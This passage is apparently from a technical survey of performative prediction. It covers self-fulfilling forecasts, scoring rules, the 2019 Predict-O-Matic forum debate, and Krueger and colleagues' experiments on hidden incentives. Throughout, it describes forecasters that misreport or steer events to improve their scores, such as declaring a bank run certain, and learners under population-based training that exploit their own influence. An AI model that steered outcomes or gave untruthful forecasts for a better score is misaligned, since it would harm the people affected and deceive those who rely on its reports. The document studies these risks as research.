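A forecast can strongly influence its outcome and still have only one stable point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes with two parts, one that does not depend on the model and one proportional to its forecast. For example, a video's watch time may depend on its quality and on how prominently a platform displays it, which depends on the predicted watch time. Plotted against the forecast, such an outcome is a straight line, so it crosses the diagonal, where outcome and forecast are equal, exactly once unless its slope is 1.

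Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes plus 1.5 minutes for every minute predicted. If the first forecast is 10 minutes, retraining raises it to 25, then 47.5, then 81.25, and so on without limit. The slope above 1 prevents convergence here, but there is still only one stable forecast, −20 minutes, which is impossible as a watch time.

Hardt showed that regularisation, a penalty on large forecasts, can restore convergence. If the penalty is δ times the square of the forecast, retraining divides each new forecast by 1 + δ, and the forecasts converge when the absolute value of the slope is less than 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the forecasts in the example approach 20 minutes. People then watch for 40 minutes, so the forecast is half the true figure even though it is stable under penalised retraining. The forecasts still rank videos by quality, which may be all that the platform needs.

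In the bank example, a similar penalty would change which outcomes are possible. With δ = 0.25, the only forecast that penalised retraining leaves unchanged is about 7%, and runs follow in 9% of cases. If the penalty instead pulled forecasts towards 1 with the same strength, the only such forecast would be about 94%, and runs would follow in 92% of cases. A developer could add either penalty just to make training converge.

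Limits on the forecast can instead add stable points. Suppose that when the forecast is p, the chance of the event is 2p − 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1. Without the cutoff, the only stable point would be 0.5. The cutoff makes 0 and 1 stable as well, and repeated retraining takes every forecast except 0.5 to one of them.

With many parameters, such limits can also make stable models hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding one becomes hard just above the uniqueness threshold, even with squared loss and a straight-line response. The smaller the error a developer will accept, the closer to the threshold the problem becomes hard. They also proved that any method based on refitting models needs exponentially many refits. Both results are for the worst case with many parameters. For a single probability,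 a graph of f is enough to find every stable point.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that stable models exist for any finite sensitivity under the usual conditions on the loss. They also settled the case where εβ/γ is exactly 1, in which ordinary retraining can cycle. Their algorithm finds a stable mixture of models, and when εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of those models is itself stable.

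The bank example shows why averaging can fail above the threshold. If the newspaper printed 0.1 for a randomly chosen half of the banks and 0.9 for the rest, this mixture would be stable, because no single forecast would fit the resulting data better. But printing the average forecast, 0.5, would produce runs in 47.6% of cases.

### Forecasts of what a group will do

In the bank example, one number summarises how all the depositors respond. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) models the individual decisions behind such a response. In its collective-risk game, each player has a sum of money and can give up a fraction c of it to cooperate. If too few members of a group cooperate, everyone in the group loses their remaining money with probability r. A forecaster announces who will cooperate, and the players use the forecast to decide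 whether to cooperate.

When c is less than r, a player does better by cooperating only if their contribution would bring the group exactly up to the required number. The table shows what happens in a group of three that needs two cooperators, when c is 0.2, r is 0.4 and everyone trusts the forecast.

| Forecast | What the players do | Correct predictions | Average expected money left |
|---|---|---|---|
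| Nobody cooperates | Nobody cooperates | 3 of 3 | 60% |
| One cooperates | The other two cooperate | 0 of 3 | 87% |
| Two cooperate | The same two cooperate | 3 of 3 | 87% |
| All three cooperate | Nobody cooperates | 0 of 3 | 60% |

Four forecasts would be perfectly accurate. Three have a different pair of players cooperating, and the fourth has nobody cooperating. Each describes a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who alone acted differently would do worse. Góis and colleagues showed that the self-fulfilling forecasts in their game are exactly the strict Nash equilibria when players fully trust yes-or-no predictions and are never indifferent between their options. The forecast that nobody cooperates is always one of them if every group needs at least two cooperators.

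They also showed that some self-fulfilling forecast makes every group succeed if all players belong to a single group, if success requires everyone to cooperate, or if it requires nobody to. In other networks there may be no such forecast. Suppose three players stand in a line, and each player's group consists of that player and any immediate neighbours. If two-thirds of each group must cooperate, rounded up to a whole person, both players in each end group have to cooperate. But the middle player would rather rely on the two end players than cooperate. Universal defection is then the *only* self-fulfilling forecast, so even a unique stable point can be a bad outcome. If the forecaster instead falsely announced that only one end player would defect, all three would cooperate and every group would succeed.

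Even when a good self-fulfilling forecast exists, retraining may not reach it. Góis and colleagues proved this for a single group of N players whose forecaster repeatedly predicts that everyone will do what they did last time. If the first forecast is random, then under the proof's assumptions the probability that everyone ends up defecting approaches 1 as N grows, differing from 1 by a term of order 1/N.

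Suppose a group of 100 needs 50 cooperators. If the first forecast names exactly 50, those 50 cooperate and the forecast is stable. If it names 49, the other 51 players each expect to be the 50th cooperator, so they all cooperate. The next forecast names those 51, and each player concludes that their own contribution is unnecessary, so nobody cooperates. Any other first forecast leads everyone to defect immediately. If the first forecast is equally likely to name any number of cooperators from 0 to 100, cooperation survives with a probability of 1 in 101.

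The researchers also simulated networks of 20 players over 20 rounds, with trust that rose or fell according to the forecaster's past accuracy. They trained some neural-network forecasters to predict accurately and others to increase the number of successful groups. The forecasters trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless the required share of cooperators was 20% or 30%. Those trained for group success produced more cooperation but were less accurate. These results show a possible conflict between accuracy and welfare, but they don't measure how real people would behave, because the simulated players calculated their best responses exactly and the training used knowledge of how they made decisions.

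### Several forecasters at once

A forecaster with weak influence of its own can also belong to a system with several stable points. Suppose two newspapers cover the bank, and the chance of a run is f applied to the average of their forecasts. If one newspaper keeps its forecast fixed, the other has half as much influence as before, so the slope it faces is never above 0.62. An auditor who examined that newspaper alone would correctly conclude that it had only one stable forecast.

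However, the two newspapers together have the same three stable points as before. Their forecasts are both stable only if each equals the chance of a run, so both newspapers must print the same number: 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. When both retrain, the average of their starting forecasts determines where they end up. If one starts at 0.2 and the other at 0.9, the average is 0.55, which is below 0.6, so both end at 0.1.

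*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a general test for such systems. It uses a matrix of how strongly each forecaster's model can move each forecaster's best model, including its own. The spectral radius of the matrix is the factor by which the network multiplies a disturbance each round in the long run. If it is below 1, there is exactly one stable combination of models, and retraining converges to it from any start. For the two newspapers, every entry can be as high as 0.62, which makes the spectral radius 1.245, the sum of a row. The pair fails the test, although each newspaper would pass on its own.

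Convergence also depends on how the influences are arranged. Suppose four forecasters form a ring in which each affects only the next, with a strength of 0.8. An earlier test, which took the square root of the sum of the squared influences, gives 1.6 and so cannot guarantee convergence. The spectral radius is only 0.8, which does guarantee it. The theorem assumes that each forecaster finds the exact best model for the current data. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) shows that, with limited data, the forecasters converge with high probability if the combined influence is less than half the curvature of the losses.

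Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed systems above the threshold in which every forecaster that learns from its own observations must accumulate extra loss for a time. This period lengthens as the spectral radius approaches 1 from above, and at 1.01 their proof covers 50 rounds. These systems still have a unique stable point, but noise prevents the forecasters from identifying it quickly. The researchers stress that a spectral radius above 1 removes the general guarantee but does not show that a particular system is unstable. The spectral radius is also hard to measure, because each entry in the underlying matrix depends on how one forecaster would react if another had used a different model.

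*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows that interacting forecasters can fail to settle even when there is only one stable point. In its model, each forecast pushes the shared outcome in the opposite direction, and the only stable point is also the optimum. The forecasters converge to it if they update in small enough steps. But for any fixed step size, the system can become chaotic once their collective influence is large enough, and tiny differences in the starting models then lead to very different paths. Adding more forecasters can be enough to cause this.

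Randomising over models avoids these failures in one sense. Farina and Perdomo extended their result on low-regret algorithms to several forecasters, each with its own loss, without restricting how people respond. The combinations of models that the forecasters used over time form a mixture that is stable for all of them. In the bank example, both newspapers could print 0.1 on half the days and 0.9 on the rest, and neither would find a fixed forecast that fitted the records better.

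## What maximising accuracy would choose

Retraining leads the newspaper to a stable forecast that depends on where it started. A forecaster could instead look for the performative optimum by working out the chance of a run after each possible forecast, calculating each forecast's expected score, and publishing the one with the best score. Whether training produces such forecasters is a separate question from what they would publish.

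### Why predictable outcomes score best

If a forecaster can influence an event, as with the coin whose bias shifts with the forecast, it can lower its expected Brier loss by making the event very likely or very unlikely, as well as by being accurate. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe this as steering towards easier forecasting problems.

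Every strictly proper scoring rule creates the same incentive. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of the forecast p when the true chance is q, where higher scores are better, and let G(q) = S(q, q) be the expected score of a truthful forecast.

1. For a fixed forecast p, the expected score is q times the score if the event happens, plus 1 − q times the score if it does not. Plotted against q, this is a straight line.
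2. Because the rule is strictly proper, the highest line at any given q is the one for the forecast p = q. G therefore runs along the upper edge of all the lines.
3. The upper edge of a set of straight lines curves upwards. In mathematical terms, G is strictly convex, so between any two points its graph lies below the straight line that joins them.

The expected score at a fixed point p is G(p). If p lies between two other fixed points, G(p) is lower than at least one of their scores. Oesterheld and colleagues state in their Proposition 4 that, for any number of outcomes, a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points never has the best score. For a yes-or-no event, the best fixed point is therefore always the lowest or the highest, so no strictly proper rule could make 0.6 the best of the bank's three fixed points.

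Symmetric scoring rules give 0.1 and 0.9 the same expected score, but *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the 2022 forum post on which Oesterheld and colleagues based their paper, shows that other rules can favour either outcome. Suppose the newspaper's owner adds one point to the Brier score whenever a run happens. The bonus does not depend on the forecast, so the rule is still strictly proper, and a forecaster without influence would have no reason to change its report. But a forecaster that can influence whether a run happens now has a reason to cause one. The expected scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81, and a bonus for no run would reverse the order.

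### The best report in the bank example

The forecaster does not have to publish a fixed point, and in the bank example it can score better by publishing something else.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 | 0.316 |
| 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.301 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
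| 0.97 | 0.936 | 0.061 | 0.252 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 | infinite |

Under the Brier loss, the newspaper's best report is 1. Declaring a run certain raises the chance of one to 94.6%. The forecast is then 5.4 percentage points too high, which adds only 0.003 to the loss, but the outcome is more predictable than if the newspaper had published 0.9, which lowers the loss by 0.039. Under log loss, the best report is about 0.97, because log loss penalises false certainty without limit. A forecaster that maximised only its score would therefore bring about a bank run under either rule.

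It would do so because of a small asymmetry in how depositors react. If the newspaper rules out a run, the chance of a run is still 8.1%, but if it declares a run certain, the chance of no run is only 5.4%, so the alarming forecast leaves less uncertainty. If the middle fixed point were at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the asymmetry would be reversed. The best report under the Brier loss would then be 0, and only 5.4% of banks would have a run.

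A small change in the scoring rule would also be enough. If the forecaster received a bonus of 0.03 points for every bank that survived, its best report under the Brier rule would fall from 1 to about 0.03.

### Why the best report is usually not truthful

A truthful forecast is rarely the best one, because a small exaggeration costs almost nothing in accuracy but has an immediate effect on the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, the expected score changes with the forecast at the rate

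G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p),

where the primes stand for derivatives. At a fixed point, f(p) = p and the first term disappears. The second term is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome, so that f′(p) = 0, or if the fixed point is exactly where G is flat, which for symmetric rules is 0.5. Otherwise the forecaster can improve its score by moving slightly in one direction.

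For the Brier score, G′(p) = 2p − 1. At the bank's fixed point of 0.9, G′ is 0.8 and the slope of f is 0.64, so the score rises at a rate of about 0.51 as the forecast increases. Raising the forecast from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers the loss from 0.090 to 0.085.

The forum post compares this to a trader who has bought securities that pay out if some event happens. If further purchases make the event more likely, the trader may buy more at a small loss, because this raises the value of the securities they already hold. The trader is then willing to pay a price higher than their real estimate of the event's probability.

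Even when there is only one fixed point, maximising accuracy may favour a different forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues proved, in their Proposition 1, that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function with no other fixed point under which a different report scores better. Their proof starts with a response function that makes every forecast accurate, so an extreme forecast scores best. It then shifts the resulting probabilities slightly towards a single value, which becomes the only fixed point. For example, if a forecast of p gives the event a probability of f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06, the only fixed point is 0.6, with an expected Brier loss of 0.24. A forecast of 1 gives the event a probability of 0.96 and has an expected loss of 0.04.

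Their Theorem 2 shows that such cases are typical. If a smooth response function is drawn at random from a distribution that does not concentrate on particular values or slopes, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal. The theorem does not cover forecasts of 0 and 1, which can be both truthful and optimal. If a forecast of 1 makes the event certain, the forecaster has zero loss because it completely controls the outcome.

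When the newspaper's control over outcomes is incomplete, its exaggeration can be detected. A newspaper that declared every run certain would be wrong as soon as one bank survived. Under log loss the exaggeration is harder to detect, because runs would follow a forecast of 97% in 93.6% of cases. An auditor would need the records of around 200 banks to notice the difference with any confidence.

### How large the errors can be

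The formula for the rate of change also gives the size of the error. At any best report strictly between 0 and 1, the rate is zero, so

p − f(p) = f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p).

The error therefore depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome and on the scoring rule. It is at most half the steepest slope of f for the Brier score, and at most about 0.22 times that slope for the log score.

Even weak influence can cause a noticeable error. If the chance of an event is 0.625 + 0.25p, where p is the forecast, then raising the forecast by four points raises the chance by only one. The truthful forecast is about 83%, but the best report under the Brier score is 100%, and the true chance is then 87.5%. This error of 12.5 points is the largest possible under the Brier score for a slope of 0.25, compared with about 5 points under the log score.

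Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and a version of the Brier score. They modelled influence with a matrix A, drawing each column uniformly at random from all possible probability distributions. Publishing the list of probabilities p produced the true probabilities Ap. They generated 1,000 cases, stopped 52 that took longer than two minutes, and compared the best-scoring report with the truthful one in the remaining 948.

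| | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the report to the true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from the report to the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.1. The errors were usually well below the theoretical maximum for that strength of influence. They tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from an even spread across the outcomes, and they correlated slightly more strongly with how uneven the fixed point was than with the strength of the influence.

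The simulations show that errors of this size are easy to produce, but not how large the errors would be in practice. They used random matrices rather than ones estimated from a real market or institution, and they assumed that the forecaster knew its influence exactly. Because the response was linear, each non-degenerate case had only one fixed point, so the simulations could not show how a forecaster would choose among several.

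### Changing the scoring rule

For a yes-or-no event, a designer can make the errors as small as desired by choosing a scoring rule for which G′(p)/G″(p) is small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule with G′(p) = e^(Kp), for which the ratio is 1/K at every forecast. If the steepest slope of f is L, the error is at most L/K.

In the bank example L is 1.245, so K must be 124.5 to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point. The rule then penalises the same small misreport about a billion times as heavily when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Nobody could pay a human expert on that scale, and Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained with such a rule might be much worse at forecasting chances near 1/2. They proved that, for a given strength of influence, the disparity in penalties must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, whatever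 the rule.

The rule also makes the forecaster prefer some fixed points to others. Since this G increases with p, the forecaster would choose the highest one, publishing about 0.913 and producing runs in 90.8% of cases. If the rule were reversed, it would publish about 0.095, and runs would occur in 9.8% of cases. Both forecasts are nearly truthful, so the designer's choice of formula determines how likely a run is.

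Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the errors arbitrarily small for every response function of a given steepness. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and G is a surface above it with contour lines like those on a map of hills. Some stretch of contour is always nearly straight, and a small error along it lowers the forecaster's expected score only slightly. If depositors or voters respond to that error in a way that moves the true probabilities uphill, the score rises by more than the error lowers it. Forecasts of a yes-or-no event lie on a line, so there is no contour to move along. The proof guarantees only small errors, about 0.013 times the strength of the influence when that influence is weak.

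A different approach is to stop rewarding predictability. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the true chance. The true chance is unknown, but it is possible to estimate the squared gap if the same forecast applies to several similar cases. If the event happens in a share r of n cases, the estimate is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for random variation in r, so the estimate's expected value is (p − f(p))². In the bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all have an expected penalty of zero, and any other forecast would have a positive one. The score would reward truthful forecasts but would not favour one fixed point over another, so some other goal could determine which one the forecaster chose. This method requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions, so it cannot be used for a one-off event.

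### Forecasts about each possible decision

If a forecast influences events only through someone's decision, the forecaster could instead predict the outcome of each option. The chance of success given a decision would then not depend on the forecast. But Boeken and colleagues show that the forecaster can still gain by steering the decision, using an example adapted from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm.

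Suppose one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 25% of the time, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster correctly gives the worse option a 25% chance but falsely gives the better one 20%, the decision-maker takes the worse option and the loss falls to about 0.19. Nobody takes the better option, so the false forecast is never tested and the forecaster's record looks perfectly calibrated. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this kind of problem in general.

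Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes using at least two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the others' average. Steering the decision-maker towards a predictable option raises all their scores equally, so none of them gains a larger reward. Hudson proves that, with a suitable decision rule, the decision-maker takes the best option in every equilibrium and receives honest forecasts about it. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

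Hudson also tested the idea in a simulated environment with eight options and eight outcomes. In the ordinary version, training accounted for how each forecast would change the decision. The models became more accurate about the options that the simulated decision-maker chose, but their accuracy across all the options improved early on and then became much worse. At that point the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving.

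### Whether predictable worlds are bad ones

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worry that a forecaster seeking accuracy would push the world towards highly stable states, which are easy to predict but not generally good. They note, for example, that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. They argue that a model might maximise accuracy, without assuming that models generally will, and that even this apparently harmless goal would be unsafe.

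The results above support part of this argument. A forecaster that maximises its score has an incentive to influence the world, and under symmetric rules it prefers the more predictable of two fixed points. But the score rewards only how predictable the forecast outcome is, and a bank certain to survive is as predictable as one certain to fail. Accuracy-seeking causes harm only if the most predictable outcome the forecaster can bring about is also a bad one. In the bank example, this depends on whether the middle fixed point is at 0.6 or 0.4, which has nothing to do with the depositors' welfare.

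Hudson's simulation provides a little evidence in the other direction, because the options that were better for the decision-maker tended to have more predictable outcomes. But Hudson generated both the outcomes and the decision-maker's preferences at random, so this does not show that good outcomes are usually predictable in real life.

The danger is greater for a forecaster with broad influence. A forecast about one bank can do only limited damage, but according to the forum post, influence may compound across many predictions. A forecaster might make one bank more predictable just by reassuring its depositors, but making thousands of human activities more predictable might mean restricting them. This possibility is a reason for concern about very capable systems, though none of the theorems establishes it.

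People cannot be relied on to prevent a terrible outcome by refusing to act on the forecast that leads to it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such refusals would only encourage the forecaster to find outcomes that *look* good to people, who are poor judges of complicated futures. Some people would also act on the forecast anyway. If a model predicts that share prices will fall, each investor is better off selling, even if all of them would prefer that prices did not fall. The depositors who read the newspaper are in the same position.

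A designer who knows which outcomes are good could reward them directly, as with the bonus of 0.03 for each surviving bank. Boeken and colleagues describe a more general version for forecasts about decisions, which rewards the forecaster according to the decision-maker's utility and adds a small accuracy score to keep the forecasts truthful. It works if the options differ in expected utility by more than some known amount. But the designer has to specify what counts as a good outcome. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a forecaster with such a reward is effectively an agent, and people hoped to avoid building an agent by building a forecaster.

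## Whether trained forecasters act on their own influence

In the bank example, a forecaster that maximised its expected Brier score would declare a run certain, and runs would follow in 94.6% of cases. This incentive matters only if training produces a forecaster that follows it. Most training methods fit a model to past outcomes, so the model has no direct way to learn what a different forecast would have caused.

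### Two ways to improve a forecast

Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, changes a model in small steps, each in a direction that reduces its loss. For a single forecast p under the Brier loss, there are two ways to work out that direction. If training holds the outcomes fixed, the slope of the expected loss is

2(p − f(p)).

If training also counts the effect of the forecast on the outcomes, the slope is

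2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p).

The first slope is zero only at a fixed point. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson call this the stop-gradient case, after a programming command that makes software treat a quantity as a constant when calculating slopes.

At a forecast of 0.55, the chance of a run is 53.8%, slightly below the forecast, so training with outcomes held fixed lowers the forecast. Training that counts the forecast's effect on the outcome raises the forecast instead, because a higher forecast makes the outcome more predictable.

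| Starting forecast | Final forecast, outcomes held fixed | Final forecast, effect counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

Even when training accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome, small training steps may miss the performative optimum. A forecast that starts at 0.3 settles near 0.03, with a loss of 0.078, although a forecast of 1 would have a loss of 0.054.

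When a newspaper trains its forecaster on past forecasts and their outcomes, it treats the outcomes as fixed, whether or not anyone intended this. If y is 1 when a run happens and 0 when it does not, the slope of the squared error for one bank is 2(p − y). This averages 2(p − f(p)), where f(p) is the probability of a run when the newspaper prints p. The slope has no f′ term because each record contains only the outcome that followed the printed forecast.

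Treutlein and Hudson proved that small enough steps of this kind converge to a nearby fixed point if f has a slope below 1 there. Nearby forecasts therefore move toward 0.1 and 0.9 and away from 0.6, as with retraining. When f(p) = 1 − p, small steps also settle at 0.5, whereas full retraining alternates forever.

They consider this kind of training safer because the forecaster reports what it believes and the training doesn't favour any fixed point for its effects. But the starting forecast still determines whether 10% or 90% of banks have a run, so the method is safe only if every fixed point that training might reach is acceptable.

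Other common methods do take into account the forecast's effect on the outcome. Policy-gradient methods try different forecasts at random and shift towards those that scored well. Q-learning estimates the average score of each forecast and chooses the one with the best average. A newspaper that tried forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 1 on many banks would record average losses of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.054, and would choose 1. It would not need to know anything about depositors, because their reactions already affect the scores.

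### The Predict-O-Matic debate

In 2019, contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, argued about whether a system trained only to predict could end up steering events. Abram Demski started the discussion with *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a machine that predicts almost anything. An intern notices that several answers might each come true if the machine gave them, and worries about how it will choose. A mathematician points out that the machine only adjusts its answers towards what it should have predicted, so it might settle on a self-fulfilling answer or keep cycling between answers.

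John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a prediction machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Machine-learning systems, in this view, are "dualists" that treat data about themselves like any other data. While the machine is still computing a forecast, the result is not yet available to it, so it cannot take the forecast's effects into account. Maxwell compared it to a stock analyst who concludes that a share is overvalued, then realises that publishing this opinion would lower the price. The analyst can search for a column that will still be true after people read it, but a simple predictor would not perform this extra step.

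Evan Hubinger replied that training would tend to remove the dualism. A model that has to predict a world containing itself needs a description of how it makes predictions. It already has the machinery for making them, and since training favours simple models, it should use the same machinery for both. Maxwell answered that people have brains without automatically knowing how brains work, and the two did not reach agreement. Hubinger and colleagues later gave simplicity as a reason for optimism, arguing that because prediction is such a simple objective, it should be easier to train a model that really pursues it than one that pursues any other objective they knew of.

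Lukas Finnveden's objection was about the training data. If developers train a model on a fixed set of past events and then freeze it, its predictions cannot affect the data used to judge it. But if they score its predictions against later events, training will favour models whose predictions come true, including predictions that are self-fulfilling. Maxwell accepted that this could happen with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its outputs, but had been thinking of ordinary supervised learning. Finnveden's argument is strongest for a method that tries random changes and keeps those that improve the score. Gradient descent on new outcomes also leads to self-fulfilling forecasts, but does not select the one with the best score.

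The forum post *Predictors as Agents* made the stronger claim that a powerful predictor would choose whichever fixed point was easiest to predict. Its author later withdrew the argument. Suppose a model predicts A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and each prediction makes itself come true. The data will contain 70% A and 30% B, so training the model to match them does not push it to change the proportions, even if B is easier to predict in detail.

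A small asymmetry can upset this balance, as in a model that Vanessa Kosoy described in reply to Maxwell. A predictor chooses between A and B at random, according to how likely it considers each. Its prediction always comes true when it predicts B, but only 99% of the time when it predicts A. If it predicts B in a fraction s of rounds, B happens in a slightly larger fraction, s + 0.01(1 − s). The predictor therefore learns to consider B more likely and eventually predicts B every time, even though it assumes that its predictions have no influence.

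The drift can be very slow. If the predictor weights all past rounds equally, its expected share of A predictions halves only when the number of rounds grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. If predictions of A failed half the time, a fourfold increase in rounds would halve it.

Maxwell awarded the prize to a commenter, Bunthut, who showed that a predictor's beliefs about itself could be self-fulfilling. Suppose the predictor roughly describes itself as a box that always makes the self-fulfilling prophecy that leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The predictor works out that such a box would give the lowest probability that would prove accurate once given, because worried people keep more paper and so use more paperclips. Giving that answer makes it correct, so the predictor gives it. The predictor doesn't want paperclips, but it acts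 as if it did because it believes it will act that way.

In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that a predictor could reach fixed points without any concept of itself. For example, it might believe that some other predictor is always right, and revise its picture of the future until that predictor's forecast comes true in it. People could also ask the predictor the same question repeatedly while it learned how they had reacted to its last answer. This would amount to retraining, and the answers could settle at a stable point without anyone looking for one.

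### Four routes to steering

Hudson lists four ways in which steering could arise even if developers never train a model on the effects of its forecasts:

- The model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, either because developers designed it that way or because it learned to do so.
- Something other than gradient descent might select among models, such as competition between companies.
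- A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it can influence outcomes.
- Developers might build powerful models with a method that does not use gradients at all.

The bank example shows how selection could favour more predictable outcomes even if no forecaster considers its own effects. Suppose a newspaper group has one forecaster in each of two cities, and both learn by ordinary gradient descent. The first settles at 0.1, with a loss of 0.09. The second starts at exactly 0.6 and stays there, with a loss of 0.24. If the group keeps the more accurate forecaster and uses it in both cities, the second city will have far fewer runs. But if the first forecaster had settled at 0.9, the same policy would have raised the share of banks with runs in the second city from 60% to 90%.

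Historical data contain no cases in which the new model's forecasts influenced the outcome, so a model that would exploit its influence and one that would ignore it can fit the data equally well. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the same two researchers, posting as Rubi and Johannes, suggest one reason to expect truthful reporting. A model that maximises its score must estimate the probabilities and then work out which report would score best. On historical data the second step does not improve the score, so training may favour the simpler model that reports its estimates. Such a model would favour neither a fixed point of 80% nor one of 30%. But the researchers do not treat this argument as a guarantee, and they say that current methods cannot establish whether a model considers how one prediction affects others.

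### The first experiments

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether the choice of training method could make a learner exploit its influence. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner would not learn to follow it, however long it trained. They designed very simple problems, or "unit tests", in which a learner that could detect the incentive would almost certainly follow it.

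In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step.

1. Both numbers are zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero.
2. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first varies only when a hidden switch is on.
3. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the switch is off at the next step, and the first number is then exactly zero.

Predicting just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but makes the next step easier. If the first number also has a variance of 1 when the switch is on, honest predictions have a total expected error of 2 per step, while a learner that always keeps the switch off has an error of about 1.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts above 0.5 for the second number.

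The researchers compared ordinary gradient descent with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At fixed intervals, this method replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Each learner still uses gradient descent, but the method chooses which learners to copy and replace based on their loss at the end of the interval. A learner that has been keeping the switch off will tend to have a low loss at that point, so the method is likely to copy it.

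Ordinary gradient descent almost never failed, but population-based training often did. It failed more often with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that has learned to exploit its own influence, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection. Both used the same performance measure, so the difference came from the training method.

In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. A learner trained to maximise only its current reward should always defect, even though constant defection yields −0.5 points per round and constant cooperation yields 0. Population-based training again produced learners that cooperated, even when selection took place after every step and so could not directly reward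 long-term success. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because present and past cooperation are correlated, so a learner that cooperates now is probably benefiting from having cooperated in the last round.

The same effect appeared in Q-learning without any selection between learners. The learner chose the action with the higher estimated reward 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, so its estimate of the reward for cooperating was too high. The learner started in the cooperative state with a made-up record of a bad result from defecting. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and some of these failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. Without those starting conditions, it always learned to defect.

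### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender predicted which article each user would click. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in similar articles, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked the top article. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by learning what users wanted, by changing their interests, or by driving away users who were hard to predict.

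The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the service.

Faster learning alone could have caused some of this change, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those trained with selection had changed their users more than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive. The researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, and the pattern held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and user loyalty changed faster than interests. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effect of selection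 under those conditions, not about real audiences.

A proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices accuracy now to make the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the first learner gains no advantage over its rivals. Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary gradient descent and prevented all the Q-learning failures. However, with only ten learners and selection after every step, learners in the second test still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

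In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users when combined with selection, and it made learning harder without selection. The copies of the simulation started with the same users, but those users changed differently in each copy, so what a recommender learned in one could be wrong in the next. A real news service would face the same difficulty if it moved recommenders between different audiences.

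### Forecasters that ignore their own influence

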